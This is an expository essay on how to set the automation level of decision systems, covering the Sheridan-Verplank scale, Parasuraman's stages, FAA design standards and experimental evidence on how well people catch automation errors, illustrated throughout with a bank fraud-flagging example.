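# Choosing an automation level from reliability, error cost and reversibility

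## What is being decided when an automation level is set?

An automated decision system is a machine, usually a computer program, that does some or all of the work of deciding what to do about a case and carrying it out. Its automation level is how much of that work people leave to the machine, from none to all. Suppose a bank's software flags a card payment as likely fraud. The software can advise a clerk, who then blocks the payment or lets it through. It can also block the payment itself once the clerk agrees, block it unless the clerk objects within a set time, or block it at once and report afterwards. All four designs have the same fraud model, clerk and payment, but they differ in who must act for the payment to be blocked and what happens if nobody acts.

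### The ten-level scale

Engineers have had terms for these differences since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could divide the control of remotely operated undersea vehicles, and much later work starts from its ten-level scale. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not. Sheridan simplified the wording in 1992, and *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduced that version. Applied to the flagged payment, it runs as follows.

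| Level | What the computer does | The flagged payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk looks for fraud unaided |
| 2 | Lists every possible action | The screen shows all the clerk could do: pass, hold, phone the customer, block |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | The screen shows "hold" and "block" |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The screen shows "block" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The software blocks after the clerk's yes |
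| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The software blocks when the time runs out, unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The software blocks and sends the clerk a report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The clerk can look the block up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports the blocks it selects for reporting |
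| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The clerk plays no part |

Up to level 4, the computer only helps with the choice, and the clerk does the blocking. From level 5 the computer does the blocking. At level 5 it needs the clerk's approval first, while at level 6 it can go ahead without approval once a set time runs out. At level 7 the clerk finds out only after the block is in place, and can at most undo it. If the clerk is at lunch, there is no block at level 5, the block happens at level 6 when the time runs out, and it happens at level 7 without any wait for the clerk.

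Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, place the main break between level 5, which requires a person's approval, and level 6, which gives a person time to veto. They call the approval requirement a "gate", which stays shut until a person opens it, and the veto window a "switch", which a person may throw but need not. They object that the scale treats this change of kind as one more increment. The objection seems right, and levels 7, 8 and 9 show a related problem, since they differ only in what the clerk hears after the system has acted. The level number is therefore a label and a poor measure of how much authority has moved.

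A lower level isn't always safer, either. At level 5, a payment may go through while the clerk is at lunch, and if it was fraudulent, the money is gone. Requiring approval protects customers from wrong blocks, but it doesn't stop fraudulent payments from going through unless the bank also holds each suspect payment while it waits for an answer.

The scale does not include criteria for choosing a level. Critics complained about this, and Sheridan answers in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original work was never meant to provide them. Criteria came later, most influentially in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), which puts the effects on human performance first.

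### Four stages of one decision

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own automation level. At the bank, the software gathers the details of the purchase, uses them to estimate how likely fraud is, chooses whether to block the payment, and carries out the block. The bank can fully automate the gathering and analysis, since no clerk could read every payment, and still leave the choice to a person. Automation levels also differ between stages in TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners. It detects an approaching aircraft and picks the avoiding manoeuvre, such as a climb, without help from the crew. But pilots may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, and TCAS as Inagaki described it could not fly the manoeuvre, so he placed it at level 4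 for both choice and action.

Most systems therefore have no single level of automation, and a low level at the last stage can also be a mistake. Inagaki's example is a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots began to climb as soon as a ground proximity warning sounded, but they forgot to retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier. Inagaki argued that retracting the brake automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to think of a case where a pilot wants full thrust and the speed brake together.

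Automation at the early stages also limits what people can do at the later ones. Some airliners delay the bell for an engine fire during take-off until the aircraft has reached a certain height (Inagaki mentions 400 feet) or a certain time has passed, to avoid distracting the crew. There are good reasons for this design, but it means that automation determines what the pilots know. Similarly, a clerk who sees only the payments that software has flagged may notice that a flag is wrong, but she can't notice a fraud that the software missed.

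A level can also change during the day. Airline pilots commonly steer and manage the climb themselves at take-off, hand vertical navigation to the automation during the climb, hand over steering as well in cruise, and take one of the two back for the descent. Inagaki argues that a designer has to decide who does what *and when*. A bank might require a clerk's approval during office hours and let the software block on its own at night, when there is no clerk to ask.

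### What the person does

A person can have any of four roles. With approval, the machine acts only after a person says yes. With a veto, the machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time. With monitoring, a person watches the running system and can step in, but does not approve each action. For example, a supervisor might turn the software off when the number of blocked payments jumps, without ever looking at an individual payment. With review after the fact, people check all or a sample of the machine's actions. The ten-level scale includes approval and veto, and its level 7 supports review because the machine informs a person after it acts. The scale has no level for monitoring because it describes one action at a time, while a monitor watches a stream of them.

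The common "loop" terms refer to these roles. Approval puts a human "in the loop", veto and monitoring put a human "on the loop", and review after the fact leaves the human "out of the loop" at the moment of action. "On the loop" has a military background. The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), as quoted by Computerwoche, predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would be "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses "out of the loop" for the highest of four levels of autonomy.

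Usage is not settled, though. Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and as on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. A mandatory sign-off is therefore in the loop, however routine it has become. Somebody who watches carefully and decides not to interfere is on the loop, since the outcome would have been the same without them. This agrees with common usage, but Baum and Laux also place periodic review on the loop, in an "asynchronous" form, because someone who reads last week's blocks can change how the system treats next week's payments. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing oversight work, follows them.

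The dispute arises mostly because people have different payments in mind. A reviewer can improve decisions about later payments but cannot prevent errors in earlier ones, and that limitation outweighs the benefit when a single error is very expensive. The distinction depends on whether the check comes before the action, not on how much time passes. If the bank collected proposed blocks all day and released them only after an evening check, Baum and Laux would not class that check with the weekly audit.

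They also describe what they call anticipatory control, in which people set limits before the system runs, watch how it behaves, and revise the limits. A bank does this when it allows automatic blocks for some types of purchase but not others. Setting an automation level is a form of anticipatory control.

One person can also hold several roles in the same system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that requires its driver to confirm each lane change, picks a route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Calling the whole car "human in the loop" would be wrong about two of its three functions. The bank has a smaller version of this problem, because stopping one payment and freezing the customer's account are separate decisions that may need different levels.

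Newer scales for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps for a user, name their levels after the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) has five: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Approval sits in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, but "approver" is one step from the top of these five because the agent seeks approval only in specified risk scenarios, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes it, and does everything else without asking. The user's control therefore depends heavily on who decides which actions are risky enough to ask about. Feng and colleagues list that as an open question, along with how to keep users from giving meaningless approvals. Unlike the bank's fraud clerk, whose job is to check, the person approving an agent's requests is the one who wanted the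 task done, which, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes, blurs the line between user and overseer.

### The quantities behind the choice

Which role suits a given decision depends on facts about the decision, the machine and the person. Five of them matter most:

- Error cost is the loss that a wrong action or a wrong failure to act causes, whoever bears it. A wrong block leaves a traveller unable to pay for a hotel room, and a missed fraud leaves the bank or the customer out of pocket.
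- Reversibility is whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the effects. The bank can lift a block quickly, but it cannot give back the flight that the customer missed because of it.
- The decision window is the time between the moment a decision is needed and the moment it is too late. Once the thief has withdrawn the money, a block on the payment achieves nothing.
- Validated reliability is an error rate that tests under stated conditions support, together with its statistical uncertainty. A count of wrong flags in a known sample of last year's payments qualifies, and a vendor's assurance that the product is highly accurate does not.
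- The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the human check finds and corrects in time. At the bank it includes the wrong blocks that a clerk prevents, or lifts before they do harm.

Thieves change their methods, so an error rate that was accurate for last year's sample may now be out of date. A difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it handles in use is called distribution shift.

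The five quantities are not independent. A short decision window lowers the catch rate, because a clerk with seconds to answer will miss things she would find in ten minutes. Easy reversal makes review after the fact more attractive, because a late correction still repairs most of the damage. The catch rate depends on both the person and the role, so nobody can infer it from the machine's test results alone. Weighed against the cost of the clerk's time, these quantities determine whether a check is worthwhile.

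### Why "keep a human in the loop" is not an answer

Organisations that deploy such systems often promise to keep a human in the loop, but this promise doesn't set the automation level. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a typical definition, that human input remains in the process "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. All four of the bank's designs could meet this definition, including the one where the clerk gets a report afterwards. The phrase also covers people who never take part in live decisions, such as annotators who label examples while a system is still learning.

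Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems. A remotely controlled vehicle has a loop for a human to be in, because information comes back from the sensors and instructions return to the motors, but they see no such return path in abstract decision-making. They would instead ask whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or only when instructed, and then what evidence there is that the person makes any difference. Where the person has no evident effect, they speak of "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Baum and Laux prefer to keep the loop terms and define them strictly. The disagreement matters little when choosing a level, because in both papers the central question is what happens when the human does nothing.

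Even a precise commitment to human approval leaves open how the person reaches a judgment. Two clerks with the same approval button can work very differently. One reads the account history and forms her own view before comparing it with the software's output. The other sees a score and a list of reasons, all supplied by the software, and judges the case based on them. Baum and Laux treat this difference as a separate dimension from the gate and the switch, and note that a human's value as an independent check often depends on it.

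The person may also be unable to use the authority that the design gives them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes cases where this happened. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a program compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many passed them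 on without proper review. These cases show that a formal human check can catch very little, but they do not show how common that is.

A system's automation level can rise in practice without anyone changing the software. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending and left the custody decision to officers, which is level 4 on paper. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the rating. The concern was that they might rely on it so heavily that the tool was in effect making the decision, although following it often is not a fault in itself, since the rating may be right. When operators rely that heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it acted alone and to design the oversight accordingly.

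The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024) for such oversight to work: the person needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the case, the freedom to overrule the machine, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's advisers lacked much of the freedom to overrule, and Robodebt's staff worked under targets that conflicted with the role. Meeting all four conditions takes time and money, so in a later checklist the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

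## Which criteria did human factors engineers propose?

Human factors engineers study how people work with machines, and they design equipment, displays and jobs to suit. They call the division of work between people and machines "function allocation". At first they compared people with machines one function at a time. Later they asked how well a person would perform in whatever job the automation left them.

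### Earlier ways of dividing the work

The best-known comparison of people and machines is the Fitts list, from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering relevant facts over long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who uses the list breaks a job into functions and assigns each one to a person or a machine, whichever does it better.

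Some entries are out of date. Perceiving patterns is on the human side, yet fraud software finds patterns across millions of payments that no clerk could read. The method also assumes that a machine can take over one function without changing the rest of the job, a problem that updating the entries wouldn't fix. Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that people and machines are complementary rather than comparable. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automation changes the work that people still do. When a bank automates the flagging of payments, for example, the clerk has to judge the software's output and learn when it tends to be wrong, which was never a function on the designer's list. Parasuraman and colleagues complained that designers had found it difficult to work out from such lists exactly which functions to automate.

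Another approach is to automate everything that technology allows. Inagaki calls this "leftover" allocation, because people get whatever the engineers could not automate. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that these leftovers include the rare and difficult cases, which people get little practice for because the machine handles the ordinary ones.

A designer can also assign each function to the machine or the employee, whichever is cheaper. This at least puts a price on automation, but comparing wages with equipment costs leaves out the cost of errors, especially those that customers pay for. It also doesn't ensure that the functions left to the employee form a job that anybody can do well.

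### The procedure of 2000

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed starting from the effects on the person. The designer takes one of the four decision stages, picks a provisional automation level for it, and asks how people would perform in the resulting system. The primary criteria are four aspects of human performance:

- Mental workload is how much of a person's attention and thought the job takes. Automation can reduce it, but automation that is awkward to set up or switch on can increase it, often when the person is already busy.
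- Situation awareness is knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. People tend to keep track of changes less well when someone or something else makes them.
- Complacency is failing to check a machine because it is usually right. It is a particular danger when the person has other tasks to do at the same time.
- Skill degradation is the loss of an ability through lack of use.

If the provisional level passes these tests, the designer applies secondary criteria, mainly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of wrong decisions and actions are. If the level fails either the tests or the secondary criteria, the designer must lower it and test the new level. The designer then repeats the procedure for the other stages.

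Suppose the bank considers level 6 for freezing customers' accounts, so that the software freezes an account unless a clerk objects within ten minutes. The clerk's workload may fall because she no longer has to answer every case, though she has to keep up with the timers. When a customer phones, she may not know that the account is frozen. If nearly all the proposed freezes are correct, she may stop reading them. After a year, she may be slower to recognise fraud on her own, which matters if the bank relies on her whenever the software is down. The bank might then ask the same questions about level 4, at which the software only suggests a freeze.

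The procedure sets an upper bound on the level of automation. If level 6 passes every test, the bank may go up to level 6, but it might stay at level 4 because its customers dislike automatic freezes. The procedure is therefore better at ruling out excessive automation than at showing that some automation is necessary, although a designer may find that people cannot cope with the workload at a low level.

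### Rules for risk and time

In the 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues give their most specific advice about choosing and carrying out an action. They define the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. When the risk is low, they favour high automation, because even a complete failure does little damage and a person who had to make every minor choice could have too little time for the important ones.

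They also accept high automation when nobody could respond in time. In their example, if sensors detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, the system lowers the control rods to shut it down without waiting for an operator, who cannot reliably act fast enough to prevent an accident. Inagaki's work on aborted take-offs, where time is also very short, supports the same exception.

The remaining case is a high-risk decision with enough time for a person to respond. Here Parasuraman and colleagues would allow high automation, even level 10, provided that nobody expects a person to step in when the automation fails. If somebody does have to take over in abnormal conditions, they say high automation may be unsuitable, and the designer bears the burden of showing that the person will still be aware, alert and skilled enough.

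This rule addresses a popular compromise in which the machine does all the work and a person stands by for emergencies. In an emergency, when practice and knowledge of the situation matter most, that person has the least of both. The designer's consistent options are to keep the person active enough to take over or to build a system that can fail safely without her. The second is hard because the machine must handle its own failures, and few designers of high-risk systems can demonstrate that theirs does.

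A further rule connects the last two stages. If software makes a high-risk choice, a person should still have to do something to carry it out, which gives her a last chance to reconsider. The bank's software might decide on a freeze that takes effect only when the clerk enters it. This safeguard is modest, because someone who enters forty freezes a day can do so as mechanically as she would click "approve". Whether the extra step prevents any errors depends on the catch rate, which the rule does not guarantee.

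### Recommended levels for air traffic control

Parasuraman and colleagues applied their model to future air traffic control systems, in which controllers on the ground keep aircraft safely apart. They recommended the following upper bounds on the level of automation.

| Stage | Highest recommended automation |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | High, if the automation is reliable |
| Analysing information | High, if the automation is reliable |
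| Choosing an action at low risk | High |
| Choosing an action at higher risk | The computer suggests one action and the controller chooses (level 4) |
| Carrying out the action | Moderate, if a computer has made a risky choice at a high level |

One of their examples of a risky choice is an aircraft that must climb through the altitudes of descending aircraft in crowded airspace. A computer can warn of the conflict and suggest ways to avoid it, but the controller should choose among them. Once the controller has made a choice, high automation at the last stage, carrying it out, mostly saves keystrokes. For example, when an aircraft moves from one controller's sector to the next, the controller can start the transfer with a single key press and let the computer complete it.

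The table is less exact than the ten-level scale. "High" and "moderate" each cover several levels, and only the row for higher-risk choices sets a maximum level that an inspector could check.

### Gaps in the model

Parasuraman and colleagues give no weights for their criteria, so they claim too much when they call their model "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. If a change from level 4 to level 6 reduces a clerk's workload but also makes her less aware of what is happening, the designer needs to know how much loss of awareness the lighter workload justifies. Two competent designers could follow every step and choose different levels. Quantitative models can narrow the disagreement if someone supplies the costs and error rates, but the 2000 procedure requires neither.

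The order of the criteria is also odd, because human performance is primary and the cost of errors secondary, yet the rules for particular decisions first sort those decisions by risk and time. For a low-risk decision, Parasuraman and colleagues accept poor awareness and fading skills because little depends on them. In practice, a designer needs to know the cost of errors and the time available to decide before the human performance criteria can help much in choosing a level.

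Parasuraman and colleagues are more careful about reliability, and advise scepticism about "hard numbers" such as a reliability of 0.997 or a mean time to failure of 100,000 hours. Each is an estimate of an average, and a designer also needs to know how widely results vary around it. Large software systems may have too many possible faults to test them all, particularly faults that appear only when new software interacts with older equipment. Other failures occur when software works as intended in a situation its designers did not foresee. The warning is sound, but it leaves open how much evidence should be enough to justify a higher level of automation.

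Reversibility is not among the criteria. A designer can account for it partly through the cost of errors, since quickly reversible mistakes usually cost less. But multiplying cost by probability hides important differences between errors. Suppose a wrong payment block costs a customer $20 and happens once in 100 cases, while a wrong account closure costs $20,000 and happens once in 100,000. The expected cost of both is 20 cents per case. A bank that corrects errors afterwards could manage the first kind well, but could do little about the second if nobody can restore what the customer lost.

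### Are levels the right thing to choose?

Other engineers reject the idea of designing around levels of automation. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than he expected. The U.S. Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went further and recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy as a basis for design.

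Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, David Woods and Matthew Johnson argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that autonomy is not a single quantity that a system has more or less of, and they counted the usefulness of levels of autonomy among the myths. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues proposed an alternative that starts from how people and machines depend on each other within a task. The designer lists the subtasks and the abilities each one requires, then asks which party can do each subtask alone, which could do it with help, and which could improve the other's work. The answers determine what each party must be able to see, predict and direct in the other.

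The bank's software may be unable to determine whether an unusual purchase in Lisbon fits a customer's travel plans, while a clerk can find out with one phone call. Under this method, the bank would have the software show the clerk why the purchase looked unusual and let her record the trip, so that the customer's other purchases there are no longer flagged. A design with neither feature could have the same automation level, 4, and work much worse.

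Johnson and colleagues cited the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge as evidence for coactive design. Operators in the competition directed simulated robots through disaster-response tasks, and the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which used coactive design, placed first among 26 teams from eight countries. The result shows that the method can produce a very good system, but not how much the method contributed to the win, since the teams also differed in skill, software and experience.

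In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (2020), computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that a system can have high levels of both. A digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can change the settings. Shneiderman recognises exceptions. An airbag must work without human control because a person has no time to act, and playing the piano is worth doing largely because a person does it.

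He is right about whole systems, and the one-dimensional scale obscures the point, but the four stages already allow for much of it. The camera measures light automatically and lets the photographer choose the moment, so automation is high at one stage and low at another. The trade-off between control and automation remains for a single choice at a single moment. A bank can give a customer more control by letting her set her own spending limits, and more automation by enforcing them instantly, but it must still decide whether a suspicious payment goes through when she doesn't answer her phone. Coactive design can give people better information and controls, but it doesn't remove that decision.

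Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered another critic, David Kaber, who doubted how useful the taxonomy was for design. Wickens, who had helped write the 2000 paper, combines stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which increases when a machine takes on more of a stage or moves on to a later one. A higher degree helps while the automation works but hurts when it fails. He argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of this model can address some of Kaber's concerns. His defence is reasonable but limited. A designer can use this trade-off to predict whether performance will improve or worsen, as long as experiments support it, but will still need something like Johnson and Bradshaw's questions to design what the clerk sees and does.

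### What the FAA took over

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a design standard for the systems and equipment that it buys, builds and tests, including those for air traffic control. *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 edition, reproduces the ten levels. Under this chapter, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action (level 4) for tasks with "greater uncertainty and risk", but high levels are acceptable where uncertainty and risk are relatively low. This rule is almost the same as the air traffic recommendation of 2000, but it is not independent support for it, because the FAA credits the rule to a 1998 National Research Council report on air traffic control that Parasuraman and Wickens had helped to edit.

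The standard recommends this ceiling ("should") rather than requiring it ("shall"). It does require some broader principles. Automated systems must leave the user in command, and must not make people so dependent on automation, or so out of practice, that they can no longer recover safely from an emergency. Designers may automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing human involvement, awareness or performance. Read literally, that last requirement would rule out most automation, since automating a function is usually meant to reduce human involvement.

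The approach of the Fitts list also appears in the same chapter. The FAA advises designers to automate only functions that machines perform well, and to leave people the functions they perform better and tasks that need flexibility in an unpredictable environment. This advice does not fully fit the rest of the chapter, which repeatedly warns that automation can leave people bored, distracted or out of practice even when the machine performs its own function well.

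The chapter also leaves a gap for decisions that are both risky and urgent. The ceiling has no exception for lack of time, and another guideline advises against decision aids "when there is insufficient time to act upon a decision". A designer who followed both would leave an urgent, high-risk decision to a person without any help. The FAA does allow automation to block a user's action, with no override, if the user has no time to decide, but this only covers stopping people from acting. The chapter doesn't cover the case in the 2000 paper's reactor example, where the machine must act because nobody else can.

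Setting the level of each of the four stages separately may split a sequence of actions that is so well practised that people perform it as a unit, with little effort. In another guideline, the FAA recommends automating such a sequence completely or not at all, because automating part of it brings no advantage and may make performance worse. If a clerk habitually opens the account, scans the history and checks the address in one run, software that does only the middle step could slow her down. The chapter recommends comparing manual, partly automated and fully automated versions in realistic simulations of the whole system, which is more demanding than judging levels on paper but can reveal problems that paper judgments miss.

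Ahlstrom (2016), in *Human Factors Design Standard*, kept the ceiling in the next major edition. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) then proposed a new automation chapter in a report for the agency, *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*. Their draft chapter retained the ten levels and the Fitts-style rule but does not contain the ceiling. They moved some material into proposed guidance on other subjects, such as teamwork between people and automation, so the ceiling's absence does not necessarily mean that they rejected it. They also softened the requirement about human involvement and awareness. In their version, a function should improve system performance "by supporting users' tasks".

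In their draft, Cardosi and colleagues propose that a decision aid offer a recommendation as long as it is at least 70% reliable. Such numbers are mostly absent from the older chapters. They cite research in which alerts that were at least 70 to 75% accurate were more useful than none, especially under heavy workload. But they also note that people rely more on recommendations when busy, and conclude that recommendations at those times must be few and highly reliable.

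A single percentage is a poor threshold, even for software that only gives advice. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, software that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time and catches no fraud. The bank needs separate rates for missed frauds and false alarms, and the cost of each, to judge whether the advice is worth giving. It also can't use the 70% figure to decide when software may act by itself, because a clerk can ignore bad advice but may not be able to undo a bad action.

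The 2021 chapter was only a proposal, and in August 2026 the agency's website still listed Ahlstrom's 2016 edition as the reference for the standard. The agency has been preparing a separate Automation Framework for aircraft, with principles and categories for approving highly automated designs. Head (2025) reported in The Air Current, from a preview of the framework, that the agency does not assume that full autonomy is inevitable or that automation is always safer.

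## How well do people catch automation's errors at each level?

A human check prevents only the errors that the person finds in time. Before the bank adds an approval step, it needs to estimate how many wrong blocks its clerks will stop. Automation can break down, so that somebody has to take over, or it can keep running and give a wrong answer that somebody has to notice. People can be good at handling breakdowns and poor at noticing wrong answers, and experiments usually measure the two separately.

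### The work that automation leaves behind

An operator who has to take over from automation lacks practice at the rare and difficult cases it leaves her, and she may not know the current state of the plant either. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone taking over in an emergency can't do.

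Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay effective visual attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

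When a computer replaces a person because it can weigh more factors, faster, the person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The bank's clerk, for example, can't check the software's decisions this way if it compares each payment with millions of others. She can judge the results better when she has information that the software lacks, for instance because she can phone the customer.

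### Taking over after a breakdown

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the difficulty people have resuming a task by hand after automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. When the program failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was that people had shifted from actively working out the situation to passively receiving an answer. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

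A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which are +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation and −1 if it worsens with every increase. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after people had to return to manual work (nine experiments). Both results fit the trade-off that Wickens described. Workload and situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, but those results were weaker and less consistent.

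The trade-off was sharpest between automation that analyses information and automation that helps to choose an action. Six experiments, including Crocoll and Coury's 1990 comparison of status information with recommendations, tested both kinds. On average, the level of automation correlated at +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after the return to manual work. One explanation is that choosing an action makes people think about the situation, so they know more about it when they have to take over.

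The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, and the same three researchers ran both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of them, which compared people's manual control of a simulated system before and after a period with automation. People whose software had only diagnosed faults, or had diagnosed them and recommended actions, improved with practice. Those whose software had also carried out the actions got slightly worse, so the loss appeared one stage later than the meta-analysis suggests. A designer who worries about breakdowns has good reason to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions, but there is less evidence about the exact stage at which the danger begins.

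Most of the pooled experiments also used students, and rankings don't show how large a loss was. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because the behaviour of such workplaces emerges from too many interactions. Their doubt seems reasonable for predictions of how large a loss will be, but it gives a designer little reason to assume that the trade-off disappears outside the laboratory.

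Airline pilots show that people can be good at handling failures. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said that technical malfunctions occur in roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots typically handle them as routine work. She also called people poor monitors. The two claims are compatible because a pilot who handles a malfunction every few flights gets much of the practice that Bainbridge's operator lacks.

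### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias means giving a machine's advice too much weight in a decision. It overlaps with complacency when a person accepts a recommendation without checking it. But a person can also show automation bias without complacency, by checking a recommendation, finding evidence against it and following it anyway.

Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to respond to ice on their aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when the aids were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended an action.

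Manzey and colleagues did not find such a difference between levels in their own experiment. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, then divided them into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed and managed faults unaided. The other three had software that correctly diagnosed 18 faults during the experiment, then misdiagnosed one. The researchers had told these participants that the software was not perfect and warned them to check it.

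| What the software did | People who avoided the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unaided group) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Diagnosed the fault | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Also recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Also carried out the actions after approval | 9 of 14 (64%) |

The aided groups differ by at most two people, so the experiment can't establish which level is best for catching errors. The contrast with the unaided group is much clearer, since nearly all the unaided students could diagnose the fault, while 18 of the 42 who saw the wrong diagnosis accepted it.

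Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. People who made the error spent less time on each reading than people who avoided it, which suggests that some of them looked without taking in what they saw. A bank could therefore require clerks to open the account history before approving a block, record that they had all done so, and still have a low catch rate.

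Aided participants correctly diagnosed about 100% of the faults that the software diagnosed correctly, against about 91% for the unaided group. Counting the one it misdiagnosed, they were right about 98% of the time. If all errors are equally serious, the aided groups did better, even though they caught little more than half of the software's mistakes. The comparison changes if the software's rare mistakes are much more serious than the ordinary ones people make on their own.

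There is less evidence about vetoes. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, also described by Manzey and colleagues, software either recommended repairs or carried them out unless the operator objected. People with the veto spent more time checking diagnoses than people given recommendations, and did better when the automation later failed completely. But they also had a fixed interval in which to object, which changed the time pressure, and strong practice effects further confounded the comparison. The experiment therefore can't show that a veto encourages checking, though it may sometimes do so.

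### Expertise, training and reliability

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but often not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

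| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated for an experiment, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists catch errors in hospitals. Radiologists might also have found some of the cases hard without any suggestion. Still, a hospital could not have told from the experts' nearly identical scores when the advice was correct how differently they performed when it was wrong.

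Letting people see the software fail during training seems to help. In two earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues summarise, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the software fail were more inclined to accept diagnoses without proper checks. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, a failure affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of correct answers did. All their aided participants had been warned that the software was imperfect, but a warning is a weak substitute for seeing it make a mistake.

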